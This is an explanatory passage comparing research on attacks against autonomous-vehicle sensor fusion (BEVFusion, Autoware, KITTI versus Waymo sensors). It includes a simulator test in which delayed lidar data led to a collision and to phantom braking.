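Of the research models, BEVFusion is probably the closest to current practice. Shahriar and colleagues write that it is widely used in industry-grade driving software, such as Autoware. Companies and public bodies have used Autoware in trials of highly automated vehicles. Results on BEVFusion are therefore probably more relevant today than results on AVOD or Frustum PointNet, which both date from 2017.

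Autoware's fusion design varies between versions. The version that Cao and colleagues tested ran separate camera and lidar detectors and required both to agree. An attack that succeeds against one version may fail against another that combines its sensor data differently.

The sensors differ as well. KITTI's recordings come from one lidar and a forward-facing camera, whereas a Waymo car has several lidars and many cameras. An attacker might have to deceive more than one of the Waymo car's lidars at once, but the studies in the table did not measure how much protection this gives.

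Shahriar and colleagues also tested delayed lidar data on Autoware in a simulator. In one run, the vehicle failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. This test included planning and control, which most detector tests leave out. But the only camera they list on the simulated vehicle was for traffic lights, so the software may have had no camera detections to compare with the delayed lidar data.
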